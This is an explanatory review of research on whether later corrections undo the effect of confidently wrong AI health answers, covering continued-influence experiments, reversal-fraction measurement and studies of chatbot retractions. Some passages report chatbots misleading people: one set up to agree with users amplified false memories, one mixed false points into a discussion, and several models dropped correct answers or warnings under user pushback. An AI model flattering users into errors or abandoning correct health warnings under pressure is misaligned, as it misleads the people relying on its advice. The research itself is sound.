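# Whether later corrections undo the effect of confidently wrong AI health answers

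## What it means to undo a wrong answer, and how it is measured

A chatbot's wrong health answer may later be corrected when the chatbot retracts it, a doctor contradicts it, or the user finds the opposite in a cited source. Psychologists were studying corrections of false claims long before chatbots existed, and they have repeatedly found that a correction can reduce a false claim's effect without eliminating it. To measure the remaining effect, a researcher has to know what people would have believed and done if they had never seen the false claim.

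In an invented case, a woman who takes a prescribed blood thinner asks a chatbot whether she can add a herbal supplement for sleep. The chatbot says without hedging that the two are safe together. This is the initial answer, the error that a later correction has to undo. A few messages later she mentions her dose, and the chatbot retracts its answer, saying that the supplement can strengthen the drug and cause bleeding, so she should not combine them. If her husband asked her that evening, she would probably say that the combination is unsafe. But she may keep the bottle in the cupboard, and when a friend on the same drug complains of bruises, she may not think to ask about supplements. Or the episode may put her off all supplements, including ones she could safely take. Nobody can tell from her own report how much of the initial answer's effect remains, because nobody knows her baseline,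 which is what she would have thought without that answer.

Questions like hers are common. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, surveyed 2,480 American adults in May 2026 and found that 29% used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. It also found that 44% of adults were not confident they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in the journal eClinicalMedicine, cites OpenAI's report that more than 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week.

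How often the answers are seriously wrong depends heavily on who is asking and what they ask. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. They based the test on 100 cases in which a primary-care doctor had asked a specialist for advice, and they counted an error as severe only if all three doctors rating it agreed. In the latest version of the study, with tests run up to June 2026, following the advice exactly carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The questions came from doctors and were full of clinical detail, so these rates may not hold for the questions patients type.

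More than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found were omissions, in which the system left out a test, treatment or warning that the patient needed. An omission contains no false statement to retract. Correction experiments nearly always introduce a false statement and then retract it, as in the supplement case, so they model the smaller share of severe errors.

Other audits give quite different figures. In one published in BMJ Open in April 2026, researchers put 50 questions to each of five chatbots and rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and another 19.6% highly problematic, according to Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice*. They tested the chatbots in February 2025, using models that are now old, and wrote the questions to push them towards bad advice. One of the researchers told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the aim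 was to create "strain". In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, which covers only weight-loss surgery, raters marked 5.4% of chatbot answers incorrect, compared with 17.3% of experts' answers, and judged half of the incorrect chatbot answers potentially harmful. So a chatbot may well be a better source than the alternatives available to the person asking. But so many people ask that even an error rate of a few per cent leaves many of them in the position of the woman with the supplement.

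Researchers have separate names for the ways of dealing with such an error. A retraction states that the initial answer was wrong, without explaining why or replacing it. Debunking explains what was wrong and why, and usually what is true instead, which is roughly what the chatbot in the invented case did. Prebunking, or inoculation, comes before the error. For example, the woman might have read a short lesson on how chatbots get drug interactions wrong, and how to spot it, before asking anything. The continued influence effect is the tendency of false information to keep shaping people's reasoning after a correction. It occurs even when people remember the retraction well, according to *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), and the standard way of measuring the effect relies on this.

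### The warehouse fire

The classic task is about a warehouse fire, not health or AI. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, adapted it from an earlier experiment by two other psychologists. They gave 64 University of Michigan students a booklet of 13 short messages about the fire investigation, one to a page, to read at their own pace without turning back. For two of the three groups, the fifth message said that a closet on the premises held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders, which made careless storage an obvious possible cause. A later message from the police investigator corrected this, saying the closet had been empty before the fire. One group read the correction immediately and the other near the end of the booklet. The third group was told from the start that the closet was empty and never read about paint or gas.

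The students then wrote down what they could recall, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and filled in a questionnaire. Ten of its questions asked for facts stated in the messages. Another ten were inference questions, which asked for judgements the messages had not supplied, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse the claim. The last two questions asked whether the students had noticed any correction or contradiction.

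The inference questions are the main test of whether the correction worked. They mention neither the closet nor the correction, so the reader has to build an explanation from whatever comes to mind. Someone who blames exploding gas cylinders, rather than the bales of paper in the building, is using the false message. A question about the correction tests only whether the reader remembers it. In the supplement case, the memory question would be whether the chatbot took its answer back, and the inference question would be why the woman's friend is bruising.

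Both corrected groups referred to the paint and gas more often than the group that had never read of them. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, later ran the longer version that is now standard, with the error in message 6 of 15 and the correction in message 13. Across four online experiments, most participants could recall the correction, but participants still used the error. They may have failed to recall the correction at the right moment, though psychologists still dispute the cause. In the experiments with typed answers, writing that the shop held a lot of flammable things did not count as using the error, because the answer named neither the paint nor the gas.

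### Three groups and a fraction

A continued influence effect shows that something is left over after a correction. To find out what share of the original effect has gone, a researcher needs three groups, with people assigned to them at random. One never sees the error and supplies the baseline. One sees the error and no correction. One sees the error and then the correction. The share of the effect that the correction removes is the reversal fraction:

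reversal fraction = (uncorrected − corrected) / (uncorrected − baseline)

In a hypothetical study, people on blood thinners rate the supplement's safety from 0 to 100. The average rating is 40 among people who never saw the chatbot's answer and 70 among those who saw it uncorrected, so the answer added 30 points. If the corrected group averages 52, the correction removed 18 of those 30 points, and the fraction undone is 0.6. An average of 70 would give 0, and an average of 40 would give 1, a full return to baseline. An average of 34 would give 36/30, or 1.2, meaning that people think the supplement is less safe than they would have if the chatbot had never mentioned it. An average of 76 would give −0.2, meaning that the correction made matters worse, which researchers call a backfire effect.

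The fraction compares group averages, so it doesn't show how much individuals differ. A value of 0.6 might mean that everyone has moved 60% of the way back, or that six people in ten have dropped the error entirely while the other four still fully believe it. The second possibility is more worrying for a dangerous drug combination, and only the spread of individual answers can show it.

*Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* (Porter, Velez and Wood, 2023) used the full design on a health subject, but with claims already circulating online rather than AI answers. In each of three trials, the 10,600 participants either answered questions straight away, saw a false claim first, or saw the false claim followed by a fact check. The false claims lowered the accuracy of beliefs by 0.09 points on a four-point scale and the fact checks raised it by 0.16, a reversal fraction of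 about 1.8.

A value that high is partly a success, but the fact checks could also clear up mistakes that the experiment had not planted. In the control condition, 51% of participants already agreed that the Gates Foundation would profit enormously from the vaccines, and 36% that some of the vaccines permanently alter DNA. The baseline is what people would have believed anyway, which can itself be wrong. If most people on blood thinners assume that anything herbal is harmless, a correction with a fraction of exactly 1 returns them to that dangerous belief.

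Many experiments leave out one of the groups. Johnson and Seifert's 1992 study had no uncorrected group, and neither did a close replication with 44 French speakers, *I know It's false, but I keep thinking* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023). Participants in the replication answered six questions, dividing ten points among four possible explanations each time, so an explanation could collect at most 60 points. People who had read the error and its correction gave 21.7 points to explanations that fitted the error, against 15.8 from people who had never read it. Some of the error's influence clearly survived, but without an uncorrected group the study can't show how much the correction removed. If an uncorrected group had given 25 points, the fraction removed would be 0.36; if it had given 45, the fraction would be 0.80.

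The 15.8 points also show why the never-exposed group matters. People with no reason to suspect paint and gas still found them a plausible cause, so a corrected group's score above zero isn't by itself evidence that the misinformation still affects them. A study that compares only corrected with uncorrected people, a common design, can show that a correction helps but not whether it removes the whole effect.

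People who read only the correction may not be a true baseline group. Connor Desai and Reimers included such a group in two of their experiments. The correction had to mention the paint and gas to deny them, and these people referred to the paint and gas about as often as those who had read both messages. Connor Desai and Reimers concluded that having a cause available in memory may be enough to produce the effect. Laurent and colleagues object that the same result could mean that the correction had worked completely. The baseline group for the reversal fraction should therefore not hear of the error in any form.

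Some researchers compare each person's rating with their own earlier one instead of using a separate baseline group. This requires fewer participants, but it attributes anything else that changes between the two ratings to the error and its correction. In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2021) asked 403 Dutch speakers to rate a fictional German hospital on a scale from −5 to 5, before and after a news article that praised its COVID-19 recovery rates or reported terrible death rates. About half of them then read a correction. After the correction, people who had read the bad news still thought worse of the hospital than at the start, and people who had read the good news also ended below their starting point. The researchers concluded that bad news continues to influence people after it is corrected and that correcting good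 news backfires. But on general impression the two corrected groups ended in almost the same place, 0.47 and 0.53 points below where they began. People may be harsher the second time they rate a hospital, or any correction may make the hospital look dubious. A group that rated the hospital twice and read nothing in between would have tested the first explanation.

People who are asked twice may also repeat their first answer to seem consistent. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* used different questions at each of its four measurements to avoid this. The risk may be modest. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, a study of vaccine messages, compared people who had answered questions beforehand with people who had not, and found no sign that the early questions changed the later answers. Drift of the kind that may have affected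 the hospital ratings is harder to rule out.

### Belief, reasoning, intention and choice

The formula's result depends on which outcome the researcher measures, and four outcomes matter here. Stated belief is what the woman says when asked whether the combination is safe. Reasoning is how she uses the information to answer a question about something else, such as her friend's bruises. Intention is how likely she says she is to take the supplement this week. Actual choice is whether she takes it.

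A correction could score close to 1 on stated belief but much lower on reasoning, and inference questions are meant to detect this gap. The format of the questions can also affect the result. When Connor Desai and Reimers let people distribute points among ready-made explanations of a fire, the correction clearly reduced reliance on the error, but when other participants typed their own answers about the same fire, the reduction was too small to detect.

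Before any correction, health misinformation typically has very large effects on beliefs but small average effects on intentions, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association. The statement cites some evidence of effects on behaviour, including lower childhood vaccination rates in Italy after media coverage of the false link between a vaccine and autism, but few studies of health misinformation measure behaviour directly.

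The reversal fraction is unstable when the initial effect is small, because the initial effect is its denominator. If the chatbot's answer raises the share of people who intend to take the supplement from 40% to 42%, a chance difference of one percentage point in the corrected group changes the fraction by 0.5. In an extreme case, Porter and colleagues detected no effect of either the false claims or the fact checks on people's intention to get vaccinated, so for that outcome there was no measured effect to reverse. They could not rule out a modest effect, because their design had a good chance of detecting only effects of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more.

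### Why the errors in experiments are harmless ones

The most direct study of the supplement case would tell people on blood thinners that a dangerous combination is safe, leave a third of them uncorrected, and record what they take. No responsible researcher would run it, because the uncorrected group would go home with the wrong answer, and the reversal fraction cannot be calculated without that group.

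Correcting everyone at the end does not fully solve the problem either. Van Huijstee and colleagues expected that misinformation might survive its correction, so they considered themselves ethically bound to use claims that could not put anyone's health at risk, which is why their hospital was fictional. Porter and colleagues used false claims already in wide circulation and, at the end of the session, gave a fact check to everyone who had seen one uncorrected. As a result, they had no uncorrected group to compare with at the follow-up two weeks later.

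Most of what researchers know about reversal comes from studies using stories about warehouse fires, invented hospitals and rumours that people had already heard. They have only recently begun to run the three-group design on errors written by an AI. It is hard to say which way these substitutes bias the results. A woman whose safety is at stake may read a correction far more carefully than a student reading about a warehouse fire. But she has also had a sleepless night, has a reason to want the first answer to be true, and may have taken the first pill before the correction arrived.

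## Why people keep using an answer after it is corrected

How much a correction can undo depends partly on how firmly people believed the initial answer, and lay people seem to accept inaccurate AI medical answers about as readily as a doctor's. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors' answers to 150 patients' questions on HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, with answers generated by GPT-3, an early large language model. Four doctors rated the AI answers, and 44% were low in accuracy, meaning that most of the ratings were "maybe" or worse. The researchers then showed 96 lay people a mixture of answers without saying who had written them. The participants judged 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 81% of the doctors' answers. On a five-point scale, their willingness to follow the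 advice averaged 3.85 for the low-accuracy AI answers and 3.68 for the doctors', a difference that could be due to chance.

The study by Shekar and colleagues (NEJM AI, 2025) used GPT-3, a model from 2020, and its participants only imagined being patients, with nothing at stake. Health training doesn't fully protect people either. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers in India followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct answers in clear-cut cases and 58.7% of its wrong ones. The share of wrong answers they followed depended heavily on the chatbot's design. With a version called Health-Dept-Bot, it was only 9.1%, apparently because the interface slowed them down, and they still trusted 90.5% of the correct answers.

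### Tone, detail and false memories

The most obvious possible explanation is the chatbot's confident tone. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a perspective article rather than an experiment, argues that people may mistake polished language for reliability and skip the checking they would otherwise do. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier work in which confident wording raised trust even in wrong answers and hedged wording lowered trust.

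In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 Americans rated factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0 to 100, read an AI response and then rated them again. The responses were hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly"), and gave either one fact and one source or several of each with statistics. On average, people moved 10.6 points towards the AI's position after a hedged response, 13.2 after an emphatic one and 15.6 after a neutral one. People were also more likely to switch sides after a neutral response than after a hedged one, but emphatic responses did not increase switching compared with hedged ones. More detail increased both movement and switching.

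The researchers had the model write neutral responses first and then added hedges or emphasis, because it didn't hedge unless asked. So a chatbot's plain, detailed default answer may persuade people more than one that emphasizes its certainty. The experiment wasn't about health, and the AI was always right on the factual claims, so the results show how wording affects belief in general but don't measure how far people follow errors.

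Hedging would be a good safeguard if chatbots hedged the answers that were wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedging on a task unrelated to health. When researchers who knew which AI statements were wrong hedged exactly those, the share of wrong statements that people accepted fell from 59% to 34%. When the AI system had to choose where to hedge, it flagged 29 wrong statements and 13 correct ones, and the fall in acceptance was not distinguishable from chance. To hedge as accurately as the researchers did, a chatbot would need to be able to identify which of its health answers were wrong.

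Conversation can also change what people remember. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery and then asked most of them 25 questions, five of which contained false details. One question mentioned the car that had dropped the robbers off, though they had come on foot. Some people answered on a form, and others answered a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to agree with them and elaborate. Soon afterwards, false memories appeared on 36.4% of the misleading points in the chatbot group, 21.6% in the form group and 10.8% among people who had not been asked the questions. A week later, the rate was 36.8% in the chatbot group but had risen to 20.4% among people who had not been asked the questions. The gap between these two groups shrank from about 26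 percentage points to 16 because ordinary forgetting had produced errors in the comparison group too.

That chatbot led people into mistakes by flattering them, which most health chatbots presumably don't do on purpose. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, tested a subtler method. They asked 180 people to read an article, and some of them then discussed it with a chatbot that mixed false points with true ones. These people had more false memories than people who had read a misleading summary. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, each group had only 36 people, and the effect of the misleading summary was too small to distinguish from chance. One of the three articles was about drug development, the closest either experiment came to health.

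Suppose a pharmacist once gave the woman with the sleep supplement a list of things to avoid, and a long exchange with the chatbot leaves her remembering that the list showed the supplement was safe. If the chatbot then retracts its answer, the retraction may not change that memory, because she no longer connects it with the chatbot.

### The gap, the missing correction and the familiar claim

Most people in continued-influence experiments correctly remember what they read, so false memories explain only part of the problem. Psychologists have three main explanations for why people keep using misinformation after it is corrected, and more than one can be true at once. All three come from research on misinformation in general, mostly on invented news stories.

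One explanation is that the correction leaves something unexplained. Readers build what psychologists call a situation model, a mental account that links causes to consequences. In the warehouse story, the gas cylinders explain the explosions. When the police investigator reports that the closet was empty, nothing explains the explosions, and readers may prefer a false explanation to none. If so, errors that explain something should be the hardest to correct, and a correction that supplies another explanation should work better than a bare retraction.

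DeVerna and colleagues describe a case that shows how this might work with health advice. A 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet consulted ChatGPT, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so nobody knows exactly what ChatGPT told him. If someone had warned him early on only that bromide was a bad idea, he would still have been looking for a salt substitute.

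Another explanation is that the failure happens later, when the person has to answer a question or make a choice. Memory holds both the error and its correction, but the error comes to mind automatically and the correction takes effort to recall. When her friend complains of bruises, the woman with the supplement may think "that supplement is fine" before she remembers the retraction, or without remembering it at all. If this is right, anything that weakens memory of the correction should strengthen the error's influence, and prompting people to check their memory when they make a judgement should help, even long after they read the correction.

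The remaining explanation is that a claim feels true because it is familiar. If so, a correction that repeats the error should make it more familiar and so more believable. Researchers call this a familiarity backfire effect.

Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested that prediction in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*. They tracked the eye movements of 74 students in Sydney as they read 12 news stories, each in two short passages. In one story, the first passage said that someone had lit a bushfire deliberately. For some readers, the second passage did not contradict this. For others, it said that lightning had caused the fire, without mentioning arson. Another version reminded readers of the arson report, said that the authorities had ruled it out, and then said that lightning had caused the fire. The students later answered inference questions, such as whether it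 would be lawful to punish someone for the fire. The researchers converted the answers to a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores indicating more reliance on the error.

The average score was 0.70 with no correction, 0.55 with the lightning explanation alone and 0.49 when the correction also repeated the error. Readers who were reminded of the error were also more likely to recall that the story had changed (53% versus 32%). Repeating the error therefore helped, contrary to the strong form of the familiarity explanation. Familiarity could still matter in other ways, for instance when people see a false claim many times before anyone corrects it.

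Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because readers' eye movements showed that they noticed the correction and worked on it. They spent longer on a passage containing a correction, even allowing for its length, and less time on the surrounding details. The study had no group that never saw the error, so it could not measure how much of the error's influence remained.

Wong and colleagues also measured working memory, the capacity to hold and process information over a few seconds. Readers with more of it were no better at resisting the errors, which the researchers count against the idea that people fail to fit the correction together with the original story. That seems too strong, because the two working-memory tests had reliabilities of only 0.31 and 0.35. With such tests, a true correlation of 0.3 with resistance to errors would have appeared as less than 0.2, which a study of 74 people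 would usually miss. Skilled readers, whom the study identified with better tests, did benefit more from corrections, roughly as one would expect if people have to rebuild an account of events.

Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) make the most direct comparison of the gap and recall explanations in *The continued influence effect and situation models*. They gave 435 people a fictitious report about a waterworks that had shut down after dead fish appeared in the water. The report blamed a company for dumping toxic chemicals and later said that there was no evidence against the company. Each statement came from either a journalist or a blogger. Half of the participants learned which just before reading the statement, and the other half just after.

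This difference in timing tests the explanations against each other. If the gap explanation is right, learning that a source was only a blogger should make no difference once people have built their account of events. Under the recall explanation, they could still use that information to sort the error from the correction when they answer the final questions. Credibility made a difference only when people knew it in advance. Participants also answered questions about the story straight after each statement. Their answers suggested that the survival of the error in their updated account of events fully explained the effect of the original source's credibility and partly explained the effect of the corrector's.

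The result is good evidence against explanations that rely on recall alone, though the gap explanation doesn't account for some effects in the data either. The extra questions may also have led people to build a fuller account than they would have in normal reading. Older evidence indicates that errors last longer when people recollect the correction poorly, so poor recall probably still contributes, especially after a delay. If the finding carries over to chatbots, a user who learns that her chatbot is poor at drug interactions may not reconsider what it has already told her.

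### When people do not trust the correction

A person can also remember a correction and not believe it. In *Can you believe it?*, Ecker and Antonio (2021) ran two experiments on which qualities in a source make people accept a retraction. They separated trustworthiness, a source's willingness to tell the truth, from expertise, its ability to know the truth. Retractions worked better when they came from trustworthy sources, but expertise did not have this effect. For example, people may reasonably wonder whether a pharmacologist employed by the supplement's manufacturer would admit a problem, however expert she is.

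Disbelief in the correction can't be the whole explanation. Ecker and Antonio found that people who believed a retraction less relied on the error more, but the error still had a substantial influence after retractions that participants rated as highly credible.

The finding about trustworthiness has not held up in every study. In *Vaccination against misinformation*, another study of retractions, trustworthy sources did no better than expert ones. The paper also reports that trustworthy sources did not reduce reliance on misinformation in Ecker and Antonio's second experiment. One possible reason is that participants do not think about who is speaking unless the experiment tells them to. Another is that asking people to rate how much they believe a retraction makes them suspicious of it. The experiment by Hey and colleagues can't separate the effects of trustworthiness and expertise, because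 a journalist may seem both more honest and better informed than a blogger.

None of these experiments involved AI. A chatbot is an unusual source because many users consider it knowledgeable but may have no view on whether it is honest. When it corrects itself, the correction comes from the same source as the error.

### When it is reasonable to keep some of the belief

Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen (2020) argue in *The Rational Continued Influence of Misinformation* that it can be rational to keep some belief in an error after it is retracted, whereas the explanations above all treat this as a failure. They treat the error and its retraction as contradictory testimony. Someone who properly weighs two witnesses who contradict each other will usually end up somewhere between them, depending on how reliable each one seems.

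Suppose that before asking the chatbot, the woman in the supplement case thinks the combination is 50% likely to be safe, which is odds of 1 to 1. How far the answer should move her depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the chatbot would be to say "safe" if the combination were safe than if it were dangerous. A chatbot that says "safe" in 90% of safe cases and 10% of dangerous ones has a ratio of 9. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, she should multiply her odds by that ratio, which gives 9 to 1, or a 90% chance that the combination is safe.

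The retraction has a likelihood ratio too, and because it points the other way, the ratio is below 1. She multiplies the 9 to 1 by it in the same way:

| Correction | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the combination is safe | Belief that it is safe | Reversal fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1/2 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% | 0.2 |
| Exactly as strong as the initial answer | 1/9 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 1 |
| Backed by strong evidence | 1/30 | 0.3 to 1 | 23% | 1.7 |

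She might reasonably assign a ratio of 1/2 if the chatbot tends to back down whenever a user sounds doubtful. If it would retract a correct "safe" 30% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time, a retraction is only twice as likely when the combination is dangerous, and she should still be 82% confident that the combination is safe. An experimenter would record a reversal fraction of only 0.2, even though she has made no reasoning error. The last row could represent a pharmacist showing her reports of bleeding in people who took both. Her confidence ends up well below her baseline because she has learned about the supplement as well as the chatbot.

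Being 82% sure is still a poor reason to take the pills when there is an 18% chance of a dangerous bleed. The calculation shows what she should believe, but her decision also depends on what she could lose.

Connor Desai and her co-authors found that their lay participants, as a group, made the assumptions under which continued influence is rational, although few individuals could do the full calculation. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2025), in *Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect*, similarly argue that it is rational to keep relying on a claim when the person retracting it is less credible than the person who made it.

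So an incomplete reversal does not by itself show that people have reasoned badly. To show that, an experimenter has to know what the right belief would have been, and nobody knows that for a story about a warehouse or a waterworks. Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2025) avoided this problem in *Retractions* by using coloured balls. The computer picks a "truth ball" at random, yellow or blue, and puts it in a box with four "noise balls", two of each colour. Participants see the colours of balls drawn from the box, each put back before the next draw, and say how likely it is that the truth ball is yellow.

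The box holds five balls. Three are yellow if the truth ball is yellow, and two are yellow if it is blue. One yellow draw therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3 to 2 and should raise a 50% belief that the truth ball is yellow to 60%. Sometimes the computer then reveals that an earlier draw was a noise ball. That draw is now worthless as evidence, so belief should return exactly to where it would have been without it, which is a reversal fraction of 1.

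In an experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues, retracting a piece of evidence only partly undid its effect on beliefs. Participants formed beliefs from coloured draws, some of which were later retracted. A new draw moved beliefs by 7.4 percentage points on average, and after a retraction beliefs remained 3.2 points away from where they would have been had the retracted draw never appeared, which suggests that retractions reversed a little over half of the effect. Retractions also moved beliefs about 50% less than a new draw of the opposite colour, though the two carry the same information. Participants were paid for accuracy and the earlier draws stayed on the screen, so forgetting probably wasn't the cause. The task also had no story that a retraction could leave incomplete, and no untrustworthy source. Gonçalves and colleagues think retractions are harder to reason about because they give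 information about the evidence, not directly about the truth. People have to work out how much the evidence had supported an answer and then subtract it. Participants were slower and less accurate after retractions, and did better when the retracted draw was the latest one, since they only had to return to their previous answer.

The experiment leaves out almost everything that matters about a health question, but it shows that some of the shortfall is a reasoning error, even when trust and memory play little part. It doesn't show how much of the shortfall in other experiments is error, because people in those experiments may have had good reasons to doubt the retraction.

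The colour example also depended on the computer choosing at random which draw to check, so that a retraction gave no information about the other draws. If people think that only bad statements get retracted, each retraction makes the remaining statements look sounder. Someone whose chatbot withdraws its answer about the supplement may become more confident in its advice about her dose, even though nobody has checked that advice. This inference is sensible if the chatbot catches most of its errors but dangerous otherwise.

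### Whose confidence matters

In quiz experiments, confidently held errors are often the easiest to correct, contrary to what the evidence so far would suggest. Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001), in *Errors Committed with High Confidence Are Hypercorrected*, asked people general-knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence in each answer and then showed them the right one. On a later test, people were more likely to have fixed the errors they had been sure of than those they had been less sure of. The usual explanation is that people are surprised to be wrong about something they were certain of, so they pay more attention to the correction. People also tend to be confident about subjects they know well, where the right answer is easier to take in.

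Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *The Hypercorrection Effect Persists over a Week, but High-Confidence Errors Return*, repeated the procedure with science questions and tested half of the participants immediately and half after a week. After a week, people corrected fewer errors overall, but they still corrected confident errors more often than other errors. When they failed to give the right answer, they were more likely to repeat their original mistake if they had been confident in it. The correction had not erased the old belief, which returned when they forgot the right answer.

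The experiment by Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues seems to point the other way, because people who started with strong beliefs moved less towards the AI's position than people who started with weak ones. The type of feedback probably explains the difference. Quiz participants know that the experimenter has the right answer, and they get it straight after giving their own. People can discount an AI response, or a chatbot's retraction, as one more opinion. Quiz feedback also replaces the wrong answer with the correct one, which a bare retraction doesn't do.

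In the quiz experiments, the confident person is the one who made the error. A chatbot's answer can be worded confidently without making the user confident. A woman who has believed for years that herbal products are harmless is already confident before the chatbot repeats the claim. If she accepts the retraction, it should surprise her, and she should correct herself readily at first. Someone who had no opinion and believed the chatbot may be unsure even after an emphatic answer. The retraction will surprise her less, and she may remember it less well.

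Chatbots can also raise users' own confidence, at least when the chatbot agrees with them. In the robbery experiment, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as people who had faced no questions, and the difference lasted at least a week. A user that sure of a wrong health answer may be easy to correct during the conversation, but the quiz results suggest she is at risk of going back to it a week or so later, when she has forgotten why the combination was unsafe and remembers only that she felt certain it was fine.

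## Whether a correction is made and whether it reaches the user

In the experiments described so far, everyone in the corrected group received the correction. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to notice the error, and then the correction has to reach the person who read the wrong answer. If a correction removes 60% of an error's effect but only one in ten affected people sees the correction, the total effect falls by 6%.

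### How often models take back their own errors

The quickest correction would come from the chatbot itself, a sentence or two after the mistake. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested how often that happens with three small open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2. They asked questions that tend to produce errors, such as naming a politician born in New York City. They kept a wrong answer, such as "Hillary Clinton", only if the model contradicted it when asked separately where she was born, which showed that the model had the information to catch the mistake. Then they gave the model the question and its wrong answer, as if it had just replied, and let it continue.

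Llama retracted 26% of these wrong answers, OLMo 13% and Qwen 11%. On another set of questions, which asked for the child of a named parent, the rates were 15%, 1.5% and 3%. Between 77% and 99% of the answers the models retracted were wrong, depending on the model and the set of questions.

To find out why retractions were so rare, Yang and Jia trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to tell right answers from wrong ones on unrelated quiz questions. On the models' own answers, the probe was poor at separating right from wrong but good at predicting which answers the model would retract. Yang and Jia say the probe measures the model's momentary belief in its answer, which can conflict with facts the model states correctly when asked directly. Pushing this signal towards "wrong" made the models retract more than 70% of all their answers, right and wrong,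 while pushing it towards "right" almost eliminated retractions.

If health answers work the same way, a chatbot will rarely retract an error that its internal signal marks as correct, even when it could state the relevant drug interaction if asked directly. But these were trivia questions and small models. Yang and Jia also excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and often reverse themselves as they do. Those models may catch more errors before the user sees them.

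Models can also retract too much. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) studied what happens when someone withdraws a piece of evidence but the remaining evidence still supports the answer. In their simplest task, the model has to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B starts with both priority and the highest score, so B is still the right choice after the researchers withdraw its priority. Ten open models all chose B at first, but after the withdrawal they chose B only 46.7% of the time on average. When the withdrawal called for a different answer, they were right 93.1% of the time. Letting the models write out brief reasoning raised their accuracy when B was still right from 46.7% to 74.5%, while instructions to look again at the remaining evidence helped only a little.

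The pattern was similar on two sets of logic problems but not on a task about keeping track of changing facts. In a health conversation, it could lead a chatbot to withdraw a correct warning. For example, if a chatbot advises against a supplement for two good reasons and the user shows that one doesn't apply to her, it may withdraw the warning even though the other reason still holds.

### What a retraction is worth after the user objects

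Many retractions come only after the user expresses doubt, and a chatbot that gives in to doubt will retract correct answers as well as wrong ones. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both kinds of retraction on general multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With room for a long reply, the small model Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. When Lee cut the reply short, the model corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones.

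Whether asking "Are you sure?" helps on average depends on how often the first answer is right. Qwen3-4B was right 66% of the time, and the challenge raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. If a health chatbot was right 95% of the time, and corrected wrong answers and abandoned right ones at the same rates as Qwen3-4B, challenging 100 answers would fix about two errors and spoil about 13 right answers. These rates vary with the questions. On an easier set of school science questions, Qwen3-4B abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers, and at that rate the chatbot's gains and losses would nearly cancel out.

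Diagnosis is a closer parallel to health advice. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Some versions differed only in how much they reasoned before answering. After a model picked a diagnosis, a simulated clinician argued for the correct one if the model was wrong, or for a plausible wrong one if the model was right.

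The likelihood ratios from the supplement example can show how much a change of answer should count. For each model, the table gives how often it abandoned a right answer divided by how often it corrected a wrong one. It also shows how sure a user who was 90% sure of the first answer should still be of it after the model changes its answer.

| Model and challenge | Abandoned a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the first answer, starting from 90% |
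|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, "Are you sure?", short reply | 8.4% | 12.3% | 0.68 | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B, "Are you sure?", long reply | 13.6% | 43.2% | 0.31 | 74% |
| GPT-4o, clinician's argument | 97.0% | 100.0% | 0.97 | 90% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning, clinician's argument | 45.7% | 86.4% | 0.53 | 83% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning, clinician's argument | 5.6–7.3% | 26.3–27.5% | about 0.25 | about 69% |

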